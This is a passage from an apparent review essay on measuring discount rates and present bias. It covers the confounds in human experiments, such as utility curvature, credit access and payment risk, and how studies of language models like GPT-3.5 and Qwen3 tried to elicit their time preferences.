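The cancellation works only if a €10 payment has the same utility in every week and the utilities of different weeks add up. Someone who saved the payments for a large purchase would violate these assumptions, as would someone who wanted some income in every part of the year. According to Wang and colleagues, the method's discount rates were slightly higher than those from price lists combined with lotteries, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agreement is reassuring about average discount rates, but the methods might still rank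 individuals differently.

Wang and colleagues also describe a method by Laury and other economists that fixes the prize and varies the chance of winning it. Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $100 in three weeks as much as a 55% chance of $100 in fifteen weeks. The utility of $100 is again the same on both sides, so the discount factor for the extra twelve weeks is 50/55, or 0.91. This method produced significantly lower discount rates than price lists did. It assumes that people take probabilities at face value, which research on human choice casts doubt on. Someone to whom 55% feels much like 50% would look more impatient than they are, because they would need a larger increase in probability to agree to wait.

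### Does curvature under risk apply to time?

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) argue on theoretical grounds in *Discounting Behavior* that a correction is needed. A discount rate applies to utility at different dates, not to sums of money, so a researcher who observes only money has to allow for the shape of utility. That argument is sound, but it leaves open which utility function to use. The simplest economic model uses the same function for gambles and delays. However, reluctance to gamble could have other causes, such as a dislike of uncertainty itself, that need not affect a choice between two certain payments.

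According to Cheung, studies that estimate utility curvature from choices between gambles find a lot of it, and correcting for it substantially lowers their estimated discount rates, whereas studies that estimate curvature from choices over time find that utility is close to linear. If utility over time is close to linear, the correction based on gambles makes people look more patient than they are.

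The San Diego data support this criticism. Students' curvature in the lotteries had almost no correlation with their curvature in the budgets (0.07), whereas the discount factors from price lists and budgets correlated at 0.42. Andreoni and Sprenger also calculated how far each student's price-list discount factor fell below the one from the budgets. If curvature causes this shortfall, it should be larger for students with more curved utility. The shortfall correlated strongly with curvature in the budgets (−0.74, where a lower α means more curvature) but barely with curvature in the lotteries (−0.09). The −0.74 probably overstates the relationship, because errors in a student's budget choices affect both quantities. The lottery correlation avoids that problem, though noise in the lottery measure could have moved it closer to zero.

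*Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), a companion experiment by the same two economists, added risk to the budgets. If the sooner and later payments each have a 50% chance of arriving, the standard model multiplies the utility of each by 0.5, so the best division is the same as when both payments are certain. But Wang and colleagues report that the share of choices that put everything on one date fell from 80.7% when payments were certain to 26.1% when they were risky.

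That is strong evidence against the standard model, but it doesn't establish that people have one utility function for risk and another for time. If a separate draw decides each payment, putting all the money on one date leaves a 50% chance of receiving nothing, and dividing it between the dates reduces this to 25%. People might divide the money for that reason alone. A single draw for both payments would remove this motive, because people would receive either both or neither.

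Researchers can also judge the methods by how well they predict choices not used to fit them. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) compared convex time budgets with price lists and lotteries in this way. Wang and colleagues report that the budgets predicted new choices better. This is a good practical reason to prefer budgets when studying people, but a method can predict well and still wrongly attribute a response to curvature.

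### Corner choices and violations of demand

Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2017 that corner choices and violations of demand undermine the data from convex time budgets. A corner choice puts all of the tokens on one date, which gives only a bound on the respondent's preferences, much as a row of a price list does. In the San Diego experiment, 3,036 of the 4,365 allocations were at a corner, and 36 of the 97 students never divided a budget, so the method revealed little more about them than a price list could have.

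Andreoni and Sprenger answer that corner choices are informative, because a person with linear utility should make them. Their statistical methods can also treat a corner as a limit rather than an exact preference. Both points are fair, but a person might choose corners to avoid working out a division, and the estimation would treat that as linear utility.

A person violates demand by taking more money sooner even though waiting has become more rewarding. Andreoni and Sprenger report that 8 of the 97 students did this for one combination of dates. Correcting their answers would have required moving about 25 tokens on average. Andreoni and Sprenger compare this favourably with price lists, on which 10% to 50% of people typically switch more than once.

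The comparison makes the budgets look somewhat better than they are. Someone who always puts all the money on one date can violate the law of demand only by switching all of it to the other date, so small violations must come from the 61 students who sometimes divided the money. These students' choices are also the most informative about curvature. The eight violations come from only one of the nine combinations of dates, so the share of students with at least one violation across all nine could be higher.

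Some budgets also differed only in size. With more money and the same interest rate, a student should normally take at least as much on both dates. Yet 25 of the 97 students took less on the sooner date in at least three of eight such comparisons. The average correction needed was only about 42 cents. Errors of that size probably have little effect on the pooled discount rate, but they make estimates of any one student's curvature less reliable.

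### The budget task for GPT-3.5

Chen and Liu (2025), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, describe a budget experiment that they published with two colleagues in 2023. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a decision-maker with 100 points to divide between two items at varying prices. In the time task, the items were an immediate payment and a future one. The other tasks used risky assets, payments to oneself and another person, and food. The researchers ran each task 100 times with the model and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

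The main measure was a consistency score. Choices are inconsistent if, for example, someone picks bundle A when B is cheaper and picks B when A is cheaper. The score reflects how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions, and its maximum, 1, means there are none. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human subjects in all four versions. According to the fitted preferences, it was also more patient and more tolerant of risk than they were.

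A model can score high without weighing the present against the future. Suppose it gave 50 points to each payment every time, whatever the prices. It would score 1, and it would also buy less of each item as its price rose, which the researchers checked too. Fitting the convex-budget formula to its answers would give a discount factor of 1 and an α of 0, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. A reader would conclude that the model was perfectly patient and had strongly curved utility, when it only had a habit of dividing things equally. The researchers compared the model with random choices, which rules out random answers but not this kind of habit.

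Changing the description of the task is a better check. The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units". The researchers reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit", and in a separate version they had GPT-3.5 choose among 11 options from the same budget instead of dividing the points freely. Its consistency dropped substantially both times, much more than the human subjects' did. Higher temperature settings and different demographic descriptions made little difference. Dividing the points equally would have been just as consistent under the reversed prices, so GPT-3.5 can't have been following that rule under both descriptions. Its patience in the original version may not hold under the other descriptions either.

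In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, GPT-3.5 chose between dated payments by date alone and looked extremely impatient, but in the budget task GPT-3.5 Turbo looked more patient than people. The model versions may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that the task produced much of the apparent preference.

### Near-linear utility in Qwen3-4B

More recent evidence on curvature comes from gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* offered several open models a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble that paid either a larger amount or nothing. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's average payout was between 15% below and 15% above the sure amount. The options appeared in random order under three wordings.

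With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B switched from refusing the gamble to accepting it almost exactly where the average payout overtook the sure amount. The fitted α was close to 1, so the model valued gains almost linearly. Estimates were similar for most of the other models that reasoned before answering. When models answered without thinking, their choices often barely changed with the average payout. The paper therefore estimates utility only for reasoning models, since a curve fitted to answers that don't depend on the payoffs would not describe how a model values money.

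If this α applies to choices over time, price lists need no correction for curvature and background spending doesn't matter, because an extra dollar has the same value at every level of wealth.

There are two reasons for caution about the estimate. One is mathematical. The losing outcome was always $0, so a gamble with a chance p of winning G is as good as a sure amount S when

S = G × w(p)^(1/α),

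where w(p) is the weight that the model gives to the probability. A model with linear utility that takes probabilities at face value is indifferent at S = p × G. So is a model with square-root utility that treats each probability as its square root, for example by giving a 49% chance a weight of 70%. The paper also fitted near-linear probability weights to Qwen3-4B, and a model that simply calculates averages is the more natural explanation. But the indifference points alone can't rule out the alternative, which would imply a discount rate of 22% instead of 50% in the earlier example. Lotteries with two prizes above zero, such as Holt and Laury's, would help to separate the two.

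The other reason is the dispute over human data. The researchers found that reasoning models tend to maximise average winnings even when nobody tells them to. A model can do that by multiplying each prize by its probability, which makes its utility look linear. A choice between certain payments on two dates has no probabilities to multiply by, so the model might evaluate the amounts in some other way.

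A curvature correction can accomplish little by itself, as the temporal choices of Qwen3-4B show. In the same thinking mode, the model required less compensation for longer delays, the opposite of discounting. An α of 1 would leave its discount rate unchanged, but these choices do not yield a meaningful rate. The larger Qwen3-8B did require more compensation for longer delays, so an estimate of its curvature would be more useful.

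### Why curvature needs measuring for each prompt

An α estimated under one prompt may not hold under another. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to adopt the feelings of a frightened person, it almost stopped gambling and its fitted α fell below 1. Qwen3-8B gambled so rarely under similar instructions that the researchers could not fit a stable curve. Adding a fear direction to the models' internal activations, which a later section examines, generally lowered α more gradually.

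A researcher could easily mistake such a change for a change in patience. Suppose a model has a true discount rate of 22% under every prompt. With linear utility, it would require about $122 in a year in place of $100 today. If a new persona lowered α to 0.5, it would require about $150. A researcher who assumed linear utility throughout would conclude that the persona had raised the model's discount rate from 22% to about 50%.

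The heroin persona in the previous section raised the questionnaire k of Qwen3-4B by a factor of about 1.6, possibly by making its utility more curved rather than by making it less patient. If utility was linear under the default persona, a fall in α to between 0.6 and 0.7 would be enough to produce the whole increase. The study did not measure curvature under either persona, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations.

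Measuring curvature would require lotteries under the same persona, wording and reasoning setting as the dated choices. *Sparks of Rationality* ran both kinds of task on the same models, but its analysis of the dated choices uses money premiums and delays and has no term for curvature. Estimating patience and curvature jointly would be a modest extension.

A budget task could then test whether the curvature estimated from gambles also applies to choices over time. A model with linear utility should put the whole budget on one date, except at the one interest rate where both dates are equally good. If its gambles imply an α near 1 but it regularly divides the budget, either the curvature from gambles does not apply to choices over time or the model divides budgets out of habit. Repeating the task with token values that change the interest rate would help to distinguish these explanations,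 because an equal division at every interest rate is more likely to be a habit.

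## What a delayed payment means to a respondent that cannot spend it

The curvature corrections in the previous section mostly assume that the respondent enjoys a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues found the same assumption, stated or unstated, in nearly 90% of the papers they surveyed on human discounting. But people can save money. According to the standard economic model, a 20-year-old who receives an unexpected $100 should spend about $5 more a year, or roughly a cent a day. In one experiment, participants could take a cheque immediately or a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it, so they can hardly have chosen it in order to spend the money sooner.

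A language model never spends the money. Human experiments show that much of a respondent's answer can come from what they could do with the money and from doubts about receiving it, rather than from their patience.

### Borrowing and saving around the offer

Suppose someone can borrow and save at 5% a year, and an experimenter offers them $100 today or $110 in a year. Even if they badly want money today, they should choose the $110. They can borrow $104.76 now and repay the loan with the $110, leaving them $4.76 more to spend today than if they took the $100. If the later payment were only $103, even a very patient person should take the $100, because they could save it and have $105 in a year. Everyone who can borrow and save at this rate should therefore switch from the earlier payment to the later one at $105, so the experimenter would learn the interest rate but not how patient anyone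 is.

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. If they borrow at 15% a year and save at 5%, the same reasoning settles the choice between $100 now and a payment in a year when the later payment is below $105 or above $115, but not in between. Coller and Williams argued in 1999 that a choice reveals someone's discount rate only inside this range, and that outside it the choice reflects the bank's interest rates.

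Another difficulty is that experimenters observe income but not consumption (Cubitt and Read, 2005, *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*). Cohen and colleagues give an example where this matters even inside the range. A woman would rather consume an extra $20 next period than an extra $15 now. She might still choose to receive the $15 now, which looks impatient, because she can spend part of it immediately and save the rest, and she prefers having a little more in both periods to having it all in one.

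People do not follow the arbitrage argument closely. Coller and Williams offered students $500 in one month or a larger sum in three months and, according to Becker and colleagues, found average annual discount rates of 17.5% to 20%. Telling the students the interest rates lowered these figures by a small but significant amount. Many experimenters conclude that people bracket narrowly, meaning they judge the offer by itself and ignore their bank accounts. *How soon is now?* cites several studies that support this view and more recent evidence against it. If people do bracket narrowly, their answers should not depend on their finances.

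### Choices that follow the household budget

People's answers do depend on their economic circumstances. Krupka and Stephens examined the choices of 1,194 Americans between 1972 and 1974, when inflation was rising. Cohen and colleagues report that the return people required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points over the period, and that it fell for households whose income had improved. So many people are unlikely to have become that much less patient within two years.

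Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, use a small example to show why people's answers can be unrelated to their patience. Two people each earn 3 units of income now and 3 later, can borrow and save at zero interest, and have logarithmic utility, so an extra unit is worth 1/c to someone who is already spending c. One has a discount factor of 1 and spends 3 in each period. The other has a discount factor of 0.5 and borrows 1 to spend 4 now and 2 later. For the first person, a small extra payment is worth 1/3 per unit on either date. For the second, it is worth 1/4 per unit now and 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4 later. Both are therefore indifferent between a small payment now and the same payment later. The impatient person has already acted on their impatience by borrowing, and would give this answer even if they had to spend the experimenter's money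 on the day they received it.

Dean and Sautmann then followed 1,013 poor households in Mali for three weeks. Each week the head of the household chose between 300 CFA francs in a week (about 60 US cents) and amounts from 50 to 400 francs immediately. On average, they required between four and five francs next week for each franc they gave up today. An extra $100 of income from sources largely outside the household's control, such as rent or a repaid loan, lowered that ratio by about 0.4. An illness, a theft or damage to property raised it by almost 0.3. These changes show that the same person's measured discount rate can change from one week to the next with no change in preference, but they are too small relative to the average to show that financial pressure explains most of the impatience. Every week, more than 7% of the households preferred 300 francs in a week to 350 immediately, possibly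 because they had no safe way to keep money.

Wang and colleagues suggest that cash works as a reward only where credit markets are extremely underdeveloped, because people there cannot arbitrage. The households in Mali had little access to formal finance, but their answers still varied with their savings. Where credit markets are poor, answers may therefore reflect the household's need for cash instead of the bank's interest rate.

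### Doubt about delivery

A respondent who expects a payment to fall through with probability h each month values an amount A due in D months at

V = A × δ^D × (1 − h)^D = A × [δ × (1 − h)]^D,

if utility is linear. Only the product of δ and the survival probability 1 − h affects the answer, which is the identification problem from the first section. Adding a lottery does not necessarily solve it. The method by Laury and other economists varies the chance of winning, but a respondent who also doubts that the experimenter will pay the winners still reveals only a product of patience and trust.

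To separate impatience from doubt about payment, the researcher has to vary the delivery risk. The impatient and the doubtful respondent from the first section both valued $110 in a month at $99. If the researcher deposits the $110 with a bank they both trust completely, the impatient respondent still values it at $99, but the doubtful one now values it at $110. The guaranteed offer therefore identifies the discount factor δ, and comparing it with the original offer identifies the delivery risk h.

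A constant risk of nonpayment looks like exponential discounting, but uncertainty about the size of the risk can look hyperbolic. For example, a perfectly patient person might think there is a 50% chance that the payer is completely safe and a 50% chance that the payer has a 20% risk of going bankrupt each month. They would put the chance of payment after one month at 90%, so they would prefer $100 today to $105 in a month. But they would put it at 53.4% after twelve months and 52.7% after thirteen, because a payer who survives a year is probably a safe one, so they would prefer $105 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. Researchers usually take this reversal as a sign of present bias, even though this person is perfectly patient.

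Peter Sozou worked out the general case in 1998. If the respondent's beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival to date D is exactly 1 / (1 + kD), the hyperbolic function. An experimenter can tell the explanations apart by asking again after twelve months. The patient person in the example would by then trust the payer and still wait, whereas someone with present bias would want the $100 immediately.

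Yoram Halevy (2008) linked present bias to the extra weight people tend to give certainty, since a payment today is certain and every later one is at least slightly doubtful. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger that supports this. People preferred the sooner payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving. They appeared more patient when the chances were 50% and 40%, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one.

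### Making the two dates equal

Cheung advises experimenters to make both payments equally credible, safe and easy to collect. In Mali, surveyors visited every household each week, so collecting a later payment took no extra trouble. They also began with a round that offered only future payments, to show that they would come back and pay. In the part of their study that used money, Augenblick and colleagues paid cash at the laboratory and gave everyone at least $5 on each date, so that nobody could save a trip by taking all the money at once. Other researchers use a front-end delay, so that even the sooner payment comes later than today. Coller and Williams set the sooner payment one month away.

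Augenblick and colleagues cite three studies in which present bias over money almost disappeared once the researchers controlled reliability and transaction costs, and the households in Mali showed none on average. But a front-end delay also removes the immediate option researchers need to detect present bias. No experimenter can credibly guarantee a payment several decades away.

None of this stops people from saving or borrowing money. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked people when they would rather work, since finished tasks can't be saved or borrowed. Over six weeks, participants at the University of California, Berkeley transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, taking a little under a minute per task. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the seventh week, however they had scheduled the work.

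In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. At one of these rates, each task they did in week 2 spared them half a task in week 3. They made the same decisions again in week 2, on the day the earlier batch was due. They then had to carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Everyone also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week, so they had to log in even if they postponed the rest.

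The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they decided a week ahead. When they decided on the day itself, they assigned 24.1, about 9% fewer. The estimated β for work was 0.89 (standard error 0.03). Among the 75 who also completed the money choices, the estimated β for money was 0.97 (standard error 0.01). A person's present bias over money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias over work (−0.05).

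Participants could later choose to make their advance decisions more likely to count. When this was free, 59% did so, and these were the people who had tended to postpone work. That is good evidence that they were doing more than correcting a bad forecast when they postponed it, although 91% declined the option when it cost 25 cents. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about long-run patience, because it used only a one-week delay and the margin of error around the discount factor is roughly 5% a week in either direction.

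Cohen and colleagues describe another comparison that favours effort, from a study of low-income people by Carvalho, Meier and Wang. Present bias over money differed significantly before and after payday, but present bias over work did not. Effort still has confounds. Wang and colleagues note that someone who uses up willpower in an experiment may have less for other activities, which is a kind of borrowing. Risk is another confound. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. Because Augenblick and colleagues carried out only one decision in twenty, their estimate for work may understate the bias.

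### What the remedies become in a prompt

The studies in earlier sections offered language models only hypothetical payments. A bank deposit or a weekly visit changes a person's situation, but a researcher who tests a model with hypothetical payments can change only the wording of the prompt. The remedies are still useful because they can show which considerations the model's answer depends on.

Transaction costs are the simplest case. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's stated reasons for taking $100 now over $105 in a month were largely practical. A prompt could state that both sums will arrive automatically in the same account and that a bank guarantees them. If the model then chose the $105 much more often, its earlier choices probably reflected those reasons. If its choices didn't change, the stated reasons probably didn't determine them.

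A front-end delay, which postpones even the earlier payment, means less for a model than for a person. For people, it removes the convenience and certainty of immediate cash. A model receives neither payment, so "today" and "in one week" differ only in the associations it has learned for them. The earlier payment comes in one week in the price list that Mazyaki and colleagues used, but today in the Kirby questionnaire, which is one more reason not to compare their results directly.

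A deeper problem is that a model can use interest rates to calculate the correct answer. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose on behalf of a user. If the user can borrow and save, a good adviser should recommend whichever option has the higher present value at market rates, however patient the adviser is. The 3.3% rate they fitted to GPT-4.1 for a one-year wait could simply be the model's assumption about what savings earn. *Sparks of Rationality* describes the models it tested as having a limited representation of how money loses value over time, and proposes training them to represent time and opportunity cost better. Such training might well produce orderly discount rates, but only because the models had learned finance.

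A researcher could test whether a model is calculating by varying the stated interest rate and risk of default. The table shows the smallest payment one year from now for which each of two hypothetical models would give up $100 today. Both models weight payments by their probability. One compares the offer with what $100 would earn in the bank, and the other always discounts at 10% a year.

| Stated rate for saving and borrowing | Stated risk of default | Model that compares with the bank | Model that discounts at 10% |
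|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | $102 | $110 |
| 8% | none | $108 | $110 |
| 8% | 10% | $120 | $122 |

At an interest rate of 8%, the two models are hard to tell apart, and a researcher who used only that rate might conclude that the first has a discount rate of its own. Changing the rate to 2% distinguishes them. Even then, answers that follow the interest rate would not reveal whether a model has a time preference, because an impatient person with a bank account should follow it too.

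A miscalculation can also look like impatience. If savings earn 5% and prices rise by 3%, the break-even payment for waiting a year instead of taking $100 today is still $105, because inflation reduces the value of the savings and the delayed payment equally. A model that added inflation on top of interest would put the break-even payment at about $108, and this accounting error would raise its apparent discount rate from 5% to 8%.

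To measure time preference, the prompt would have to rule out saving and borrowing, for instance by offering meals that the recipient must eat on a given date and cannot sell. If the user is the recipient, the model's reply is advice. A question about meals for the model itself has no literal answer, and the reply may describe a typical human's choice, as some models' replies state.

### Can a model have something at stake?

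With people, hypothetical money seems to work about as well as real money. Cheung cites two meta-analyses. One found no effect of hypothetical rewards on measured impatience, and the other found no effect on present bias. Cohen and colleagues review individual comparisons that mostly agree, although several had 40 participants or fewer. Cheung still recommends real payment where possible until the debate is more settled.

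The human result means that people predict fairly well what they would do if the money were real. It doesn't show that hypothetical money is good enough for models, because a model that receives nothing in either case has no real choice to predict.

Researchers could instead attach consequences to the task itself, such as a limited supply of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a limited number of steps, or extra work. One argument for counting these as incentives is that economists infer preferences from choices and do not need to know what a reward feels like. If a model gives up points to avoid extra steps, and does so less often when avoiding them takes more points, the steps function as a disincentive. Training could produce this behaviour by rewarding short or successful answers. Unlike the promised dollars, these consequences can also be real. In the repeated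 games that Abels and colleagues used, a contribution in one round could bring benefits in later rounds that the model went on to play.

The argument against using effort as the incentive is that incentives work because the respondent bears the consequence. Transcribing Greek letters is tedious for a person and takes time they could spend on something else. A model does not tire, and nothing suggests that writing a thousand extra tokens leaves it worse off. If it gives short answers, that may be a matter of style rather than an attempt to avoid effort. A step limit may not work as an incentive either, since it restricts what the model can do without making any permitted option less attractive.

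The functional argument seems strong enough to justify the experiments, provided that the researcher tests whether the model treats work as a burden. In a test based on the Berkeley design, a model could divide fifty transcriptions between its second and third replies, at several exchange rates, and then make the same decision again when the second reply is due. The software would enforce the division in one condition and only describe it in another. If the model assigned less work to the earlier reply when work done there replaced less of the later work, it would be treating the work as a burden. If it also moved work out of the reply it was about to write, that would resemble the postponement seen in the Berkeley experiment. A general tendency towards short replies could produce the same shift, so the researcher would also need a version in which postponing the work made the current reply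 longer.

Even a clean result would measure only how the model trades off one reply against the next. Converting that into an annual discount rate would require knowing how long a reply lasts for the model, and the clock time between two messages is not obviously the right measure.

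## Present bias, and the wording and complexity effects that resemble it

The standard test for present bias has two questions. One offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the other offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. In both, waiting one more day adds $10. Choosing $100 today in the first question but $110 in 31 days in the second is a preference reversal, which distinguishes present bias from steady impatience.

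In the beta-delta function, taking the $100 today means that 110 × β × δ is less than 100, where δ is the discount factor for one day. Waiting in the second pair means that 110 × δ is more than 100. Since δ is very close to 1 at any ordinary discount rate, a reversal implies a β below about 0.91. Waiting both times implies a β above about 0.91, so mild present bias is still possible. Steady impatience is an implausible reason for refusing the $110 tomorrow, since a return of 10% a day would turn $1 into more than a quadrillion dollars in a year.

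Utility curvature can't easily produce a reversal, because both pairs contain the same two amounts. Doubt about whether the money will arrive can produce one, because it affects every payment except the one made today. The wording of the questions and the difficulty of answering them can also produce patterns that look like present bias.

### What a single session tests

Someone whose preference reverses between the two questions is not necessarily inconsistent, because both answers describe what they want today. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties, which are easiest to see if we add a third question.

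| Question | Asked on | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | $100 on 1 March or $110 on 2 March |
| 2 | 1 March | $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April |
| 3 | 31 March | $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April |

Stationarity means that the answers to questions 1 and 2 match, so the choice depends on the gap between the payments, not on their distance from today. Time invariance means that the answers to 1 and 3 match, so the respondent treats "today or tomorrow" the same way on any date. Time consistency means that the answers to 2 and 3 match, so the respondent keeps to the earlier choice when the day comes. Any two of these imply the third, because two matching pairs make all three answers the same.

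A single session can include questions 1 and 2 but not question 3, so it tests only stationarity. A researcher who reads a reversal as time inconsistency has to assume time invariance, which can fail for good reasons. On 1 March, someone whose rent is due on 31 March might prefer $110 the next day to $100 that day, but prefer $100 on 31 March to $110 on 1 April. If they still prefer the $100 when 31 March arrives, they have violated stationarity without changing their mind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, whereas stationarity has none.

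Halevy asked all three questions of students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between $100 and a payment of $99 to $110 a week later. In week 0 they filled in one list with the sooner payment due immediately and another with it due in week 4. In week 4 they chose again, without seeing their earlier answers. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 satisfied all three properties. Another 25 looked stationary in week 0 but changed their answers in week 4, so a single session would have missed their inconsistency. Fifteen were not stationary but kept to their plans, so a single session would have made them look inconsistent. Only 22 of the 51 students who violated stationarity did so in the direction of present bias.

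### Wording and amounts

Researchers often estimate present bias without the reversal test, by asking about several delays that all start today and checking whether the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Subadditive discounting, which Daniel Read studied in 2001, can produce the same decline. It means that people discount more over a period when it is split into two parts than when it is left whole.

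Suppose someone values $100 in six months at $80 today, and $100 in a year at $75 today. The first answer implies an annual discount rate of 56% and the second a rate of 33%, which looks hyperbolic. A hyperbolic discounter with these answers would treat $100 in a year as equal to about $94 in six months (75/80). A subadditive discounter might treat it as equal to only $80 in six months, discounting the second half-year as heavily as the first. Asking about the second half-year separately would therefore distinguish the two. The reversal test already does something similar, because both of its pairs are one day apart.

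Read and other researchers reported in 2005 that people discounted much less when the later payment was described by its date rather than by the equivalent number of months. In the reversal test, "today" and "tomorrow" look different, while "30 days" and "31 days" look almost the same. A respondent who compares the wording might therefore ignore the extra day only in the second pair. Using calendar dates for all four payments, as in the table above, would make the two gaps look alike.

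Eran Magen, Carol Dweck and James Gross showed in 2008 that people choose the sooner payment less often when each option states that they will receive nothing on the other date, as in "$100 today and $0 tomorrow, or $0 today and $110 tomorrow". The zeros add no information, and the standard wording omits them from both the near and the distant pair of options. The omission therefore raises impatience in general and need not cause a preference reversal, but it can still lead a respondent who is nearly indifferent to refuse the $110 tomorrow.

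People also tend to discount larger amounts less, and this magnitude effect can look like falling impatience. Halevy's students required about 3.7% extra to wait a week for $100, but 5.9% extra to wait a week for $10. If a researcher fixes the sooner payment at $100, respondents need larger later payments at longer delays before they will wait, and they may discount those payments less because they are larger. Fixing the later payment instead removes most of the problem.

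### Imperfect foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, offer an explanation in which the respondent has no time preference. They imagine a perfectly patient person who estimates the value of a future event by mentally simulating it. The simulation gives the true value plus random error, and the error is larger for more distant events. Because the estimate is noisy, a sensible forecaster moves it towards the average for events of that kind.

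Let μ be that average, σ_u² the variance of true values around it, and σ_ε² × t the variance of the simulation error for an event t periods away. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate after a simulation s is

μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt) and α = σ_ε² / σ_u².

When the average is zero, the person multiplies each simulated value by D(t), the hyperbolic function with α in place of k. If α is 0.1, an event ten periods away counts for half its true value on average. A researcher who knew the true values and fitted a discount function to this person's choices would recover D(t) and conclude that the person discounts hyperbolically.

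In the paper's example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would reduce the driver's utility by 2 units, and hitting the pothole would reduce it by 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and this one is hard to make out. If the true losses have a variance of 1 and the driver's perception of them has an error variance of 9, drivers on average expect a loss of only 1.3, so they stay on course and hit the pothole. The driver is myopic in that they fail to foresee the consequence, though they care about it fully.

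These agents also reverse their choices. Most would choose the larger reward when both are far away, but as the smaller one approaches, they can judge its value more accurately than the larger one's. Unlike people who know they have a self-control problem, they don't want to commit to a choice in advance, because they expect to know more later. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that agents will appear to discount less when they have more experience, more time to think or a more familiar task. They cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount at 10% per second in an abstract choice task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing.

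The theory fits open-ended consequences better than stated sums of money. A respondent who reads "$110 tomorrow" does not need to forecast the amount, though they may be unsure how useful it will be. The theory can be tested on a language model choosing on a user's behalf, because reasoning before the answer should reduce apparent discounting caused by poor forecasts. In the titration experiment with Qwen3-4B, reasoning instead made the model refuse almost any offer of delayed money. This counts against imperfect foresight as the main explanation for that model's choices, although its reasoning was often too poor to improve a forecast.

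### A control with no delay

Even with a known amount and a known discount factor, working out a present value takes effort. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested how much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from this difficulty. They paired each choice about a delayed payment with an "atemporal mirror", an immediate payment whose value takes the same kind of calculation to work out. The mirror of $50 in 12 months is $50 "shrunk" 12 times, losing 4% each time. It is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, and participants who value it at anything else lose money.

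Five hundred people filled in 18 price lists with delayed payments and 18 matching lists with mirrors, where the payments shrank in steps instead of being delayed. The order was random, and most of the analysis uses only the set each person saw first. The delays ran up to seven years, and the matching payments shrank up to 84 times. In the mirrors, people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, as if the number of steps hardly mattered. Measured impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps in the mirrors, which is 86% as much. Fitting the beta-delta function to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which most researchers would call clear present bias, even though the mirrors involved no delay.

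Patterns that appear in the mirrors cannot come from impatience, distrust or temptation, so only what remains after subtracting those patterns from the results with real delays can be evidence of these three causes. The mirrors also capture habits that have little to do with discounting, such as switching near the middle of any list. The subtraction is inexact because a mirror states the discount factor, whereas with a real delay people have to judge how much they mind waiting, and because repeated shrinking may be more confusing than a date. The 86% therefore supports the claim that calculation errors can produce most of the pattern, but it doesn't measure their share precisely.

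Two other results from Enke and colleagues support the same conclusion. After each list, some participants said how sure they were of their valuation. Among answers given with full certainty, annual impatience fell by a factor of 2 between the shortest and longest delays, compared with 4.5 among the rest. The hyperbolic pattern also grew stronger when the researchers set a 25-second limit and wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40. Enke and Graeber had earlier found, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

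The reversal test was a much better measure of present bias than the fitted curves. Moving both payments several months into the future lowered annual impatience by about 4 percentage points in the dated choices, as present bias predicts. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by about 4 points. Calculation errors therefore did not produce the reversal and may have hidden part of it. This is probably because people who are insensitive to the length of a delay make about the same error in both pairs when the gap between the payments is the same. For human respondents, a β from a reversal test is therefore more trustworthy than one inferred from the shape of a discount curve.

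A language model needs its own control, because its errors may differ from a person's. One version could offer a choice between $100 now and $110 shrunk once by 12%, and then between $100 shrunk 30 times and $110 shrunk 31 times, by 12% each time. The first option is worth more in both pairs ($100 against $96.80, and $2.16 against $2.09). A model that chose the first option in the first pair and the second option in the second pair would show the present-bias pattern, which here is a mistake. If it chose correctly in both pairs but still reversed its choice when the payments were dated, faulty arithmetic would be an unlikely explanation.

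### Reversals in language models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* gave the $100 and $110 questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, as part of a set of sixteen questions from psychology. The amounts and dates were the same as those at the start of this section. For each scenario, the model had to state its choice and confidence level, explain its answer in under 50 words, and label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Each model received the prompt 100 times. The table gives the results for the four largest recent models in the study.

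| Model | Consistent answers | Present-bias reversals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
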